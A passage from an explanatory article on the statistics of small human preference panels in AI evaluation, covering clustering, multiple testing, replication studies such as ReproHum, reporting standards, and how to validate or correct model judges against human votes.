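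The researchers checked this with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of artificial datasets drawn from the real one. When they redrew the pairs but kept the same seven people, GPT-5 came out ahead in at least 99.9% of the datasets for both matchups. These seven readers would almost certainly prefer GPT-5 on a new set of similar premises, but it is uncertain whether other readers would.

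They also found that removing any one annotator changed the reasoning models' overall win rate by at most 4.1 percentage points, and took this to confirm that no individual was driving the results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the annotator with the 80% rate from a panel averaging 55.2% must lower the average by (80 − 55.2) / 6 = 4.1 points, whatever the individual rates of the other six.

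The paper reports that, allowing only for clustering by pair, it had 80% power to detect a margin of about 13 percentage points in one matchup, or a difference of 18 points between two matchups. The real limits are higher because these figures leave out differences between annotators. The two GPT-5 settings differed by 2.9 points, so the study cannot show whether longer reasoning helps.

### More pairs or more annotators?

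Researchers who can collect more votes can add either pairs or annotators. The better choice depends on whether annotators lean towards the same system. The table applies the design-effect formula with *r*ₚ at 1/6, first for annotators who all lean the same way (*r*ₐ = 0) and then for annotators who differ modestly (*r*ₐ = 0.05). The estimates for GPT-5 in the story study imply an *r*ₐ of roughly 0.10, so the second case is not extreme.

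| Design | Votes | Worth in independent votes, same leaning | Worth in independent votes, different leanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 annotators judge all 30 pairs | 90 | 68 | 32 |
| 9 annotators judge 10 of the 30 pairs each | 90 | 68 | 50 |
| 3 annotators judge all 90 pairs | 270 | 203 | 47 |
| 9 annotators judge all 30 pairs | 270 | 116 | 71 |
| 3 annotators judge all 300 pairs | 900 | 675 | 55 |

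When annotators lean the same way, adding new pairs helps more than collecting more votes on old ones, because another vote on an old pair partly repeats the earlier votes. When their leanings differ, adding annotators helps more. In that case, if the correlation between votes from the same annotator is 0.05, three annotators can never provide more information than 3 / 0.05 = 60 independent votes, however many pairs they read. Dividing 90 votes among nine annotators instead of three also helps, but the researchers have to find and train six more people, and each annotator's win rate is then based on only ten votes.

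Sadab and Sakhawat similarly found that with three annotators, no number of sentences would have given a reliable ranking of their eight models. With the existing 290 sentences, they would have needed 27 annotators. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation assumes that the observed spread in the models' average scores is real. By their own test, disagreement among the annotators could have produced all of that spread.

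Researchers have also studied how to divide a budget between items and ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found in simulations based on real ratings that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough with a suitable measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the best division depends on the study's purpose. More items help most when researchers only want to know whether a model matches the majority label, and more raters help when the spread of opinion matters.

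These simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by tracking who gave each rating. One of its datasets has 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. Another has social media comments that small groups rated for toxicity in batches of 20. The researchers simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another with partly scrambled answers, then tested how many ratings it took to tell the two apart.

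Keeping track of which rater gave each rating made the differences harder to detect. For the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed rose fivefold, from 500 to 2,500, on four of the eight measures and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on the other four. The fivefold figure is approximate because the researchers tried only a few numbers of ratings, none between 1,000 and 2,500.

All of this work tests how well models reproduce human labels such as "toxic" or "safe", not which of two outputs people prefer, so its recommended numbers do not apply to a side-by-side study. The warning about repeated raters still applies, because the problem comes from having the same people judge many items.

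Whether a study needs more pairs or more annotators also depends on the claim it is meant to support. If a team of three editors is choosing a tool for its own use, those editors are the whole population, so they only need to compare more pairs. A paper about what readers in general prefer needs more readers. Collecting more votes on each pair is worth the money mainly when the individual labels matter, as they do in training data.

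### Testing several criteria

Each extra criterion makes it more likely that a study will find a significant result by chance. If two systems are equal and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ for *k* tests. This is about 10% for two criteria, 26% for six and 60% for 18. Criteria such as helpfulness and inspiration usually overlap, which lowers these figures but does not remove the problem.

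The Holm correction is a simple remedy. With two criteria, neither result counts as significant unless the smaller p-value is below 0.025. If it is, the other result also counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In the running example, the criterion with the smaller p-value would need 22 wins in 30 instead of 21. Researchers can avoid the correction by naming one main criterion before they collect votes and treating the others as exploratory.

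The story study reports 18 intervals, one for each of its six questions in each matchup, and does not correct them for multiple comparisons. Five exclude 50%, all in the reasoning model's favour and all but one about empathy or emotion. Chance alone would usually produce about one, although the 18 results are not independent because the same seven people supplied them all. The weakest of the five, for how engaging GPT-5's stories were at high effort, starts at 50.1% and would include 50% after any serious correction.

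Correcting for the number of tests does not correct for clustering. In the emoji study, the Holm correction reduced the number of significant matchups from 19 to 13, but treating annotators as the sample reduced it to zero.

Researchers also run extra tests when they try the analysis with and without ties, by individual vote and by majority vote, or with and without one difficult annotator, even if they publish only one p-value. Writing down the analysis in advance prevents this.

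### Stopping early

Checking the votes as they arrive and stopping once one system has a significant lead makes false alarms more likely. Suppose researchers check after 10, 20 and 30 pairs, and stop if one system has won at least 9, 15 or 21 of them, respectively. Each of these results has a p-value below 0.05. If the systems are equal, a single check after 30 pairs gives a false alarm 4.3% of the time, but the three checks together give one 7.7% of the time. Researchers who keep adding pairs and checking until they get a significant result will eventually get one, even if the systems are equal.

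Stopping early also exaggerates the lead, since a study that stops after ten pairs will report a win rate of at least 90%.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of pairs in advance and test the results only at the end. Researchers who want to save annotators' time can instead divide the 5% false-positive rate among the planned checks. With three checks, each p-value has to be below 0.0167, which requires 10 wins out of 10, at least 16 out of 20 or at least 22 out of 30.

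### What a pilot can tell researchers

Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 votes in a pilot before the main study, estimating the margin from them, and using it to calculate how many votes the main study needs. In his example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, a margin of 0.06 over an even split, so the main study needs about 731 votes.

The number of votes a study needs, when estimated from a pilot, is much less certain than it looks. If one system wins 28 of 50 pilot votes, the 95% interval for its true win rate is 42% to 69%. If the true rate is 69%, about 75 votes would be enough to detect the difference, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. A pilot can show that one system is far ahead, but it cannot reliably distinguish a small lead from none.

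Starting from the smallest difference that would matter is safer. If a school would switch to system A only if teachers preferred it at least 65% of the time, the researchers can plan for a margin of 0.15. They need 117 independent votes, or 234 with a design effect of 2 to allow for clustering. Card and colleagues similarly recommend calculating power for a range of plausible differences. They warn against calculating it afterwards from the observed result, because a lucky result then makes the study look more powerful than it was.

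Pilots are more useful for practical questions, such as how long a pair takes to judge, how often annotators choose a tie and whether they understand the criterion. A pilot with several annotators can also show whether their preferences differ widely, which helps researchers decide between adding pairs and adding annotators. If researchers go ahead only because the pilot favoured A, they should leave its votes out of the final count, because the pilot may have favoured A by chance and including it would bias the result towards A.

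## Would another panel reach the same result?

Researchers can repeat a study in three ways. They can rerun the analysis on the same votes, which catches mistakes in the arithmetic or the code. They can ask the same annotators to judge again, which shows how steady their choices are. Or they can recruit new annotators, which is the only way to show whether anyone outside the original panel shares its preference, and a result can pass the first two tests but fail this one.

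### What a confidence interval covers

A confidence interval describes how a result would vary if researchers drew a new sample, and the calculation determines what counts as the sample. The running example's interval of 42% to 75% treats the 30 pairs as the sample, so it estimates how the result would vary if the same three annotators judged outlines for 30 new essay questions, but not how it would vary with three new annotators.

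Even a strong result from a small panel may not predict what other kinds of evaluators would choose. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators each compared two AI systems' answers to the same 120 queries without knowing which system wrote each answer. One preferred the multi-agent system in 66.7% of comparisons and the other in 68.3% (p < 0.001), and they made the same choice on 110 queries. The Wilson interval for the first evaluator is 58% to 74%. These two people would very probably favour the same system on another 120 queries. But both are quality assurance specialists at one company, so their agreement is weak evidence of what doctors or patients would choose.

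Mixed models and similar methods can support conclusions about new annotators because they also treat the annotators as a sample, but three people are too few for this to work well. In one comparison by Pandita and colleagues, based on 5,000 safety ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis did not account for who gave each rating and 0.045 when it drew a set of people and used them for every conversation.

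### One pair and many pairs

Suppose 60% of the people who might have joined a panel would prefer outline A on a particular pair. A panel of three picks A if all three or exactly two of them prefer it:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority therefore picks A about 65% of the time. Two separate panels of three reach the same decision if both pick A or both pick B, which happens 54% of the time (0.648² + 0.352²), compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

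| People who would prefer A | Majority of 3 picks A | Majority of 5 picks A | Two panels of 3 agree | Two panels of 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 54% | 57% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 95% | 98% |

Adding two people to the panel barely helps when opinion is nearly even, and it isn't needed when opinion is lopsided.

Real studies contain both close and clear pairs. The splits in the running example are roughly what would result if an average of 60% of people preferred A, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between pairs. On that assumption, a second panel of three would choose the same outline as the first on about 20 of the 30 pairs. Where the first panel chose A unanimously, the second would also choose A 82% of the time. On the nine pairs that B won 2–1, the second panel would be as likely to choose A as B.

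The overall win rate varies less between panels than the results on individual pairs, because a second panel's switches from A to B partly cancel its switches from B to A. If 60% of people preferred A on every one of the 30 pairs, two panels of three would choose the same outline on only about 16 of them. Yet both panels would give A more than half of their 90 votes about 93% of the time. The 93% assumes that each annotator's votes on different pairs are independent. If some annotators generally lean towards one system, so that those votes have a correlation of 0.05, it falls to about 77%.

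Ranking several systems takes many more people. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, recalculated its ranking with smaller numbers of raters. Coming close to the full ranking took about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five. A new panel may need more, because these smaller groups were drawn from the same raters who produced the full ranking.

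### Five annotators and every smaller panel

Zhang and Su (2026), in *DramaGrow*, examined how large a majority must be before the winner no longer depends on who is on the panel. They had four language models write five-episode Chinese drama scripts from the same 40 story settings. Five annotators, two of them with professional drama experience, compared different models' versions without knowing which model wrote them. The same five people judged 96 pairs in a first round and then 135 new pairs, made up of 60 pairs of scenes, 65 of episodes and 10 of complete series.

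All five annotators chose the same version in 81 of the 135 pairs, four agreed in 33, and three agreed in 21. For each pair, Zhang and Su then worked out what the five possible panels of four and the ten possible panels of three would have decided.

| Original split | Pairs | Panels of 4 with the same winner | Panels of 4 that tie | Panels of 3 with the same winner | Panels of 3 with the other winner |
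|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 81 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 4–1 | 33 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3–2 | 21 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 30% |

They concluded that four votes out of five is the smallest stable margin. They used the 114 pairs that reached it as the reference answers for testing model judges and kept the other 21 in a separate set of disagreements.

Every percentage in the table follows from counting and would be the same for any five voters. Only the number of pairs in each row depended on the annotators. If two people leave a 4–1 split, at least two of the remaining three were on the winning side, so the majority can never flip. In a 3–2 split, the losing side wins a panel of three only if both of its members are on it, which is true of three of the ten possible panels, one for each choice of third member. Zhang and Su acknowledge that the larger margins are stable "by construction",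 but they still list the four-vote threshold among their main findings.

The smaller panels also include no new readers. If readers in general are evenly divided on a pair, five of them will split 5–0 or 4–1 in 12 of the 32 equally likely outcomes (37.5%). The pair then counts as stable, although a new panel would be just as likely to choose the other version. Zhang and Su accept that a different panel might draw the line between preference and disagreement elsewhere. A panel of professionals might well do this, since the two professionals agreed with each other more closely in the first round than the panel did as a whole (kappa of 0.729 against 0.558).

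The vote counts allow a rough estimate of how new annotators would vote. Suppose the share of readers who prefer a given version varies from pair to pair according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for proportions, fitted to the observed votes (81 unanimous pairs, 33 split 4–1 and 21 split 3–2). A new panel of five similar people would then choose the same version on about 98% of the unanimous pairs, 85% of the 4–1 pairs and 63% of the 3–2 pairs. Most of the reference answers would stay the same, but the new panel would reverse about five of the 33 that rest on a 4–1 vote.

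Zhang and Su recruited five new people to assess the explanations that three versions of a model judge gave for pairs on which the annotators had disagreed. These reviewers did not repeat the votes. The original annotators had assessed the explanations for a smaller set of pairs. Both groups ranked the three versions in the same order, but the new reviewers found that the best version covered 65% of the reasons the annotators had given for their votes, while the original annotators found that it covered 32%.

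### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

The most systematic evidence about new annotators comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries repeated published human evaluations of language systems. CiTIUS's project description, *ReproHum*, lists a target of more than 50 coordinated attempts.

The first obstacle was finding studies to repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched a leading conference and a leading journal in computational linguistics for papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded papers that had no suitable evaluation, would cost more than $2,000 to repeat, or needed specialists such as doctors. They then wrote to the remaining papers' authors.

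| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| The search found the paper | 177 |
| It contained a suitable evaluation | 116 |
| An author replied | 45 |
| The author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| At least one experiment had no unclear details | 15 |

The papers often left out basic facts. The number of participants was unclear in 59 of the 116, and the type of participant in 37. Sixteen of the authors who replied could not send the outputs or the interface that participants had seen, usually because the author had since left a position, typically as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Small academic panels are especially prone to this because students often run them.

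Belz and colleagues selected six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, later reported flaws in every experiment the project selected. Some researchers had loaded the wrong system's outputs, some had excluded participants without a rule, and some had published incorrect numbers. An exact repeat would have copied some of these mistakes, so the project changed its plan. It would correct and standardise each experiment, have two laboratories run it, and compare their results with each other.

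In a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) call an experiment repeatable if others can run it again with the same design, and its result reproducible if the repeat gives the same result. They estimate that 5% of human evaluations are repeatable from public information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help. In a random sample of 26 experiments, the evaluation criterion was clear in all of them, the number of participants in 14, and any instructions or worked examples beyond the basics in only three.

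When other researchers repeated a study, the results often changed. Belz and colleagues could compare system rankings for five earlier repeats, and none fully kept the original ranking. One of the five was a preference study with 25 people in the original and 11 in the repeat. Its ranking reversed among native speakers but stayed the same among fluent speakers.

The project's latest results are more encouraging for simple comparisons. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repeats of six experiments.

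| Quality judged | Format | Annotators (original, then repeats) | Order of the systems in the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Best and worst of four | 7, 7 | Same |
| Closeness to the original meaning | Choice of two | Unknown, 120, 120 | Same both times |
| Readability of questions and answers | Score from 1 to 5 | 5, 5 | Same |
| Overall quality of summaries | Ranking of two | 4, 4, 4 | Same once, reversed once |
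| Preservation of meaning | Score from 0 to 100 | 6, 6 | Same for 6 of 15 pairs of systems |
| Factual errors in definitions | Yes or no | 2, 2 | Same for 1 of 3 pairs of systems |

The experiment on overall quality most resembles a small preference study. Four people ranked two systems' summaries side by side, and two laboratories each repeated this with four new people. If ties count as half a win, the average ranks give one system, MemSum, win rates of 59.5% in the original study, 53% in the first repeat and 48.5% in the second. The original rate is almost the same as system A's in the running example. With only 63 to 67 items to judge, the same underlying preference can easily produce rates this far apart. The original study was therefore too small to establish a winner, and the reversal doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

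The annotators also seem to have used ties differently. The average ranks imply that they ranked both summaries first about 40% of the time in the first repeat and about 5% of the time in the other two studies, although the design allowed this only for identical summaries.

Copying a study's conditions closely does not guarantee the same result either. In *ReproHum #0669-08*, Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat the experiment on preservation of meaning under the original conditions, but got significantly different results. Six new annotators gave the lowest score, 46 out of 100, to the system that the original six had scored highest, at 90.

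Belz and colleagues also combined the results from 2023 to 2025, which cover 26 evaluations, each of a single quality. They measured how much the systems' scores varied between studies using the coefficient of variation, which is the spread relative to the average. They call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. In ten of the evaluations, the original and all its repeats had five annotators or fewer. Three of those ten were good, three medium and four poor, and all three good ones came from the same paper. Of the 14 evaluations with seven or more annotators, 13 had values under 23.

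Relative judgements also did better than direct ones, averaging 16.35 against 23.06. Both patterns favour larger side-by-side panels, but nobody assigned panel sizes or formats at random, so the large panels may have had easier questions. Changes in scores can also mislead. The readability experiment had a medium value of 25.85 even though the systems ranked in the same order. Belz and colleagues expect the 2025 round to be the last.

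### What a paper has to report

Researchers cannot repeat a comparison if they don't know what the annotators compared. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), those papers named 204 qualities, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct criteria. They called for standard definitions and for evaluation sheets that record how each study worked.

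*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provided a sheet for researchers to fill in for each experiment, which can include several criteria but only one design. Belz and Thomson (2025) present the current version in *HEDS 3.0*, with improved questions and a new tool for completing the sheet. Researchers record, for example, how many evaluators took part, whether they were experts, whether they were paid and whether any were among the paper's authors. They also record the statistical power of the sample size.

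A form helps only if someone checks the answers. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of Quebec French sentences, includes a completed sheet that clearly describes its twelve paid, non-expert evaluators. But the sheet's answer on statistical power gives the figure as "X", apparently a placeholder left in by mistake.

Reporting remains poor in recent work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that others would need, counting a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven. About half described the guidelines for annotators, 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* includes a model paragraph to show that the essentials take little space. That paragraph gives the reviewers' agreement on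 yes-or-no questions as 73%, while the methods section gives 81%. Readers can resolve such a mismatch only with the underlying data.

For the running example, a sufficient description might look like this:

Three doctoral students in education, none of them authors, each compared the same 30 pairs of outlines for $25 an hour. The researchers drew the essay questions at random from a first-year course before generating any outlines. The annotators worked separately after three practice pairs, did not know which system wrote which outline, and could not choose a tie. System A appeared on the left in 15 pairs. For each pair, the annotators answered "Which outline would you give to a student who has to write this essay tomorrow?" A won 54 of 90 votes (20, 18 and 16 of 30 for the three annotators) and the majority vote in 18 of 30 pairs. The 95% interval for the share of pairs A won by majority,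 42% to 75%, accounts for variation across essay questions but not across annotators. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from which system each annotator chose, was 0.17. The researchers fixed the number of pairs and the analysis in advance and excluded no votes.

The paper should also link to the essay questions, all 60 outlines, the instructions and a screenshot of the annotators' screen. A table with one row per vote should list the annotator, the pair, each outline's side of the screen and the choice, and the analysis code should start from that table. These files belong in a public archive so they remain available after the students graduate.

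## Can a model judge extend or replace the panel?

Many researchers who use a model judge save effort by having a small panel vote on only a subset of the pairs. They show that the judge agrees with the panel on that subset, then use the judge to compare the remaining pairs. The win rate they publish comes from the judge alone.

### What agreement on a subset shows

Suppose a judge picks the same outline as the panel's majority on 24 of the 30 pairs in the running example, or 80%. The judge may still give the wrong win rate. If the six disagreements split evenly between A and B, the judge also gives A 18 wins. If the judge picks A in all six, A's win rate rises from 60% to 80%. If it picks B in all six, the rate falls to 40%. Researchers should therefore report which system the disagreements favour, as well as how many there are.

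Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises the practice of checking a model judge against human ratings on a subset and then relying on the judge alone. A judge can agree with people without rating the same quality. Agreement also varies by criterion. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. Agreement on helpfulness is therefore little evidence of agreement on inspiration. Researchers also rarely justify the size of the subset, and they discard the human ratings after the check.

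A judge's results also depend on the choice of pairs. Zhang and Su tested their judges on pairs of drama scripts where at least four of five annotators had agreed, and a judge will usually do better on such pairs than on close ones.

### Matching the majority more often than people match each other

In the study of arguments about single-use plastics by Bamberger and colleagues, the judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the majority of participants on 72.0% of pairs, while two participants agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. These figures alone don't show that the model was the better annotator, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals.

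The two figures measure different things. As with Lv and colleagues' experts, a majority varies less than one person's vote, and here each majority came from almost 58 votes. If 67% of participants preferred the same argument in each pair, two participants would agree about 56% of the time, but each would match the majority 67% of the time. The judge's 72% is therefore best compared with 67%. With only 50 pairs, the judge's 95% interval is 58% to 83%, so the judge may be no better than a typical participant at matching the majority.

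Nor can one judge replace the crowd, because asking the same model 58 times mostly repeats its own preferences.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison. They leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the judge or that annotator better matches the remaining annotators.

Suppose the judge and the first annotator in the running example have both compared all 30 outlines. For each pair, the researchers count how many of the other two annotators made the same choice as the judge, and how many made the same choice as the first annotator. Whoever has more matches is ahead. Each annotator was outvoted on six of the 18 split pairs, and the results might look like this:

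| Votes on the pair | Pairs | Judge ahead | First annotator ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agree | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| The other two outvote the first annotator | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The other two disagree | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 4 | 3 | 23 |

When the other two disagree, the result is always a tie, because any choice matches exactly one of them.

The judge does at least as well as the annotator on 27 pairs (90.0%), and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 26 (86.7%). Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test then subtracts an allowance from the annotator's rate. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.20 for experts. A one-sided t-test checks whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the reduced rate. With an allowance of 0.15, p is 0.025.

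The researchers repeat this for the other two annotators and correct for the three related tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the annotators, here two of the three. If all three p-values are the same, they have to be below about 0.027, so the judge beats all three annotators if the other two comparisons also come out at 0.025.

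With an allowance of 0.10, p would be 0.07 and the same judge would not beat any of the annotators. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.30. Researchers should therefore set the allowance before they see the results.

The 90% also overstates how well the judge did, because it includes ties. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would average 80% in this example. Bamberger and colleagues used the same measure, averaged over annotators, and reported 84.1% for their judge. If opinion split 67 to 33 on every pair, coin tosses would score about 66% in their study, so the judge did better than chance, but by less than a reader might think.

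Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators, because with two the test only shows which of them the judge resembles more. They also recommend 50 to 100 items, since the t-test needs at least 30 to be valid. A poor panel can make the test easier to pass, so they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

Their results show why matching the majority is not enough. In MT-Bench, where experts compared two models' conversations with a user, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items, and the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time. Yet GPT-4o did not beat any of the three experts, nor did any of the other five models. These were 2024 models, so current ones may do better.

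Calderon and colleagues also prove that a judge gets the highest possible score by always predicting the annotators' majority choice. If all three annotators miss a false date in an outline and the judge catches it, the judge loses that comparison. The test shows whether a model can stand in for a member of this panel, but not whether its judgments are correct.

### When different people judge different pairs

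The alternative annotator test works best when the same annotators judge everything. Many studies instead divide the pairs among annotators, as Wang and colleagues did with their four trios of graduate students. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test for such studies.

Their test draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and takes three human votes on each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one vote on each item with the judge's choice, and calculates alpha again. The test repeats this hundreds of times, and the judge passes if alpha falls by less than an allowed amount in at least 95% of the repetitions. The default allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the annotators' alpha is 0.40, for example, the mixed panel's may fall to 0.34.

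Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, and they recommend the test only if the annotators' alpha is at least 0.2. The running example meets neither condition, with 30 pairs and an alpha of 0.18. The minimum alpha matters because the allowance grows as agreement falls. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1. The short-story study had an average alpha of 0.07, so passing the test would have meant very little.

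With 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) counting each model's best prompt for each dataset. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness, where human alpha was 0.31. Most datasets of preferences between AI outputs had human agreement below 0.2, which is too low for a pass to mean much.

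The images in one dataset had known labels, so the researchers could check the test independently. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on these images. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This supports the test for questions with a right answer.

A model can also pass while agreeing poorly with part of the panel. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group.

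### A judge that worked on older stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* describes a judge that passed a check and then failed badly. The researchers combined several language models, which scored each story from 1 to 5 on the study's five qualities. On 97 older stories with human ratings, the judge's scores correlated at 0.644 with readers' average scores, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier method.

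They then used the judge on the 60 new pairs. It gave the reasoning model's story the higher average score in 59 of them, or 98.3%, while the seven annotators gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. Part of this gap arises because the first figure counts pairs and the second counts votes. If every vote had a 55.2% chance of going to the reasoning model, a majority of seven would choose it about 61% of the time, still far below 98.3%. For the DeepSeek pairs, the judge chose the reasoning model 95.0% of the time and the annotators 42.9%.

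Converting scores into wins made the bias look larger. In the DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model led by an average of only 0.21 points on the five-point scale, but a small lead in almost every pair produces a win rate near 100%.

Sentence length explains some of the judge's preference. Stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher scores, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. But sentence length barely differed between the two DeepSeek models, so something else must have mattered there.

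The original check had two weaknesses. The older stories differed more in quality than the new ones. The researchers also used the same ratings to choose the best model for each quality and to measure the final judge, which probably made the 0.644 too high. A check on some of the new pairs would have been more useful, as long as it measured the win rate. Agreement alone might not have revealed a problem, since agreement between people and the judge averaged 64.9%, higher than the 53.9% between annotators.

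Using more models would not have helped either. All five versions of the judge chose the reasoning models in 87% to 99% of comparisons that were not ties.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Researchers sometimes run a model judge several times and treat stable verdicts as a sign of quality. Tiwari (2026) tested this in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, using 300 answers by GPT-2, a small and very old language model. Nine annotators and two model judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times.

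| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with the human average | Average score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points higher |

The annotators agreed with one another unusually well, with an average correlation of 0.967, so their disagreements cannot explain the judges' poor results. Both judges were small models from 2024 that scored single answers instead of comparing pairs, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current judges. But a judge's consistency still does not show that it agrees with people, since a program that gave every answer 70 points would be perfectly consistent.

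For side-by-side judgements, swapping the order of the two outputs between runs is a better check, for models as well as people, but it cannot reveal a judge's preference for short sentences.

### Evidence that models and people find the same cases hard

A larger comparison is much more favourable to models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled 100 texts from each study, and 13 models labelled the same texts under the same written rules. A typical question was whether a text was about taxes.

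| Studies | Average alpha between people | Alpha between people and models, excluding the oldest model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| 7 with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks and texts. In the seven studies with higher agreement, models matched one annotator's label about 89% of the time when the other two annotators agreed, and about 66% when they did not. When the researchers wrote clearer rules for one task, alpha between the annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with people.

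Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the model is not necessarily wrong, because the text or the rules may be unclear. That is convincing for their tasks, but clearer rules cannot settle which short story an annotator prefers. Even with definitions of the five qualities, the short-story annotators had to choose according to their own taste.

Even if model judges disagree with people no more often than people disagree with each other, most of the models' errors could still favour the same system, which would distort the win rate.

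Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear cases for people to review. A small panel could also use it to choose practice pairs or revise a criterion. Agreement between models is less informative. In the short-story study, five versions of the judge could all give the same verdict on a pair that divided the readers.

### Correcting the judge with the panel's votes

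Researchers don't have to choose between the panel and the judge. They can have the judge compare every pair, have the panel vote on a random subset, and use the subset to measure and remove the judge's bias. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*. Chatzi and colleagues (2024) applied it to rankings in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, where each system gets a range of possible positions. In its simplest form, the correction is

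corrected win rate = judge's rate on all pairs + (panel's rate − judge's rate on the shared pairs)

Suppose the 30 pairs in the running example are a random sample from 300. The judge compares all 300 and picks A in 210, or 70%. On the 30 shared pairs, the choices are as follows:

| | Panel majority for A | Panel majority for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks A | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Judge picks B | 1 | 7 | 8 |
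| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The judge picks A in 73.3% of the shared pairs and the panel in 60%, so the judge overstates A's rate by 13.3 percentage points. The corrected win rate is 70% − 13.3% = 56.7%.

Without the correction, the judge's 210 wins for A in 300 pairs would give a 95% interval of 65% to 75%, and A would look like a clear winner. The corrected interval is about 41% to 72%, only slightly narrower than the panel's interval of 42% to 75%, even though the judge agrees with the panel 80% of the time. Adding the judge therefore improves precision about as much as increasing the panel's sample from 30 pairs to 38.

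Kim recommends the same basic design, with the judge rating everything in the first stage and people rating a subset in the second. Because researchers choose that subset at random, the correction works on average even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge doesn't save much work. If a judge picked the reasoning model in every pair, as the short-story judge nearly did, the corrected win rate would equal the panel's own.

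Kim also gives a formula for planning such a study. If the judge compares *N* pairs, the panel reads a share *π* of them, and *R*² is the squared correlation between the panel's results and the best prediction from the judge's, the design is worth

*N* / (1 + (1 − *π*)(1 − *R*²) / *π*)

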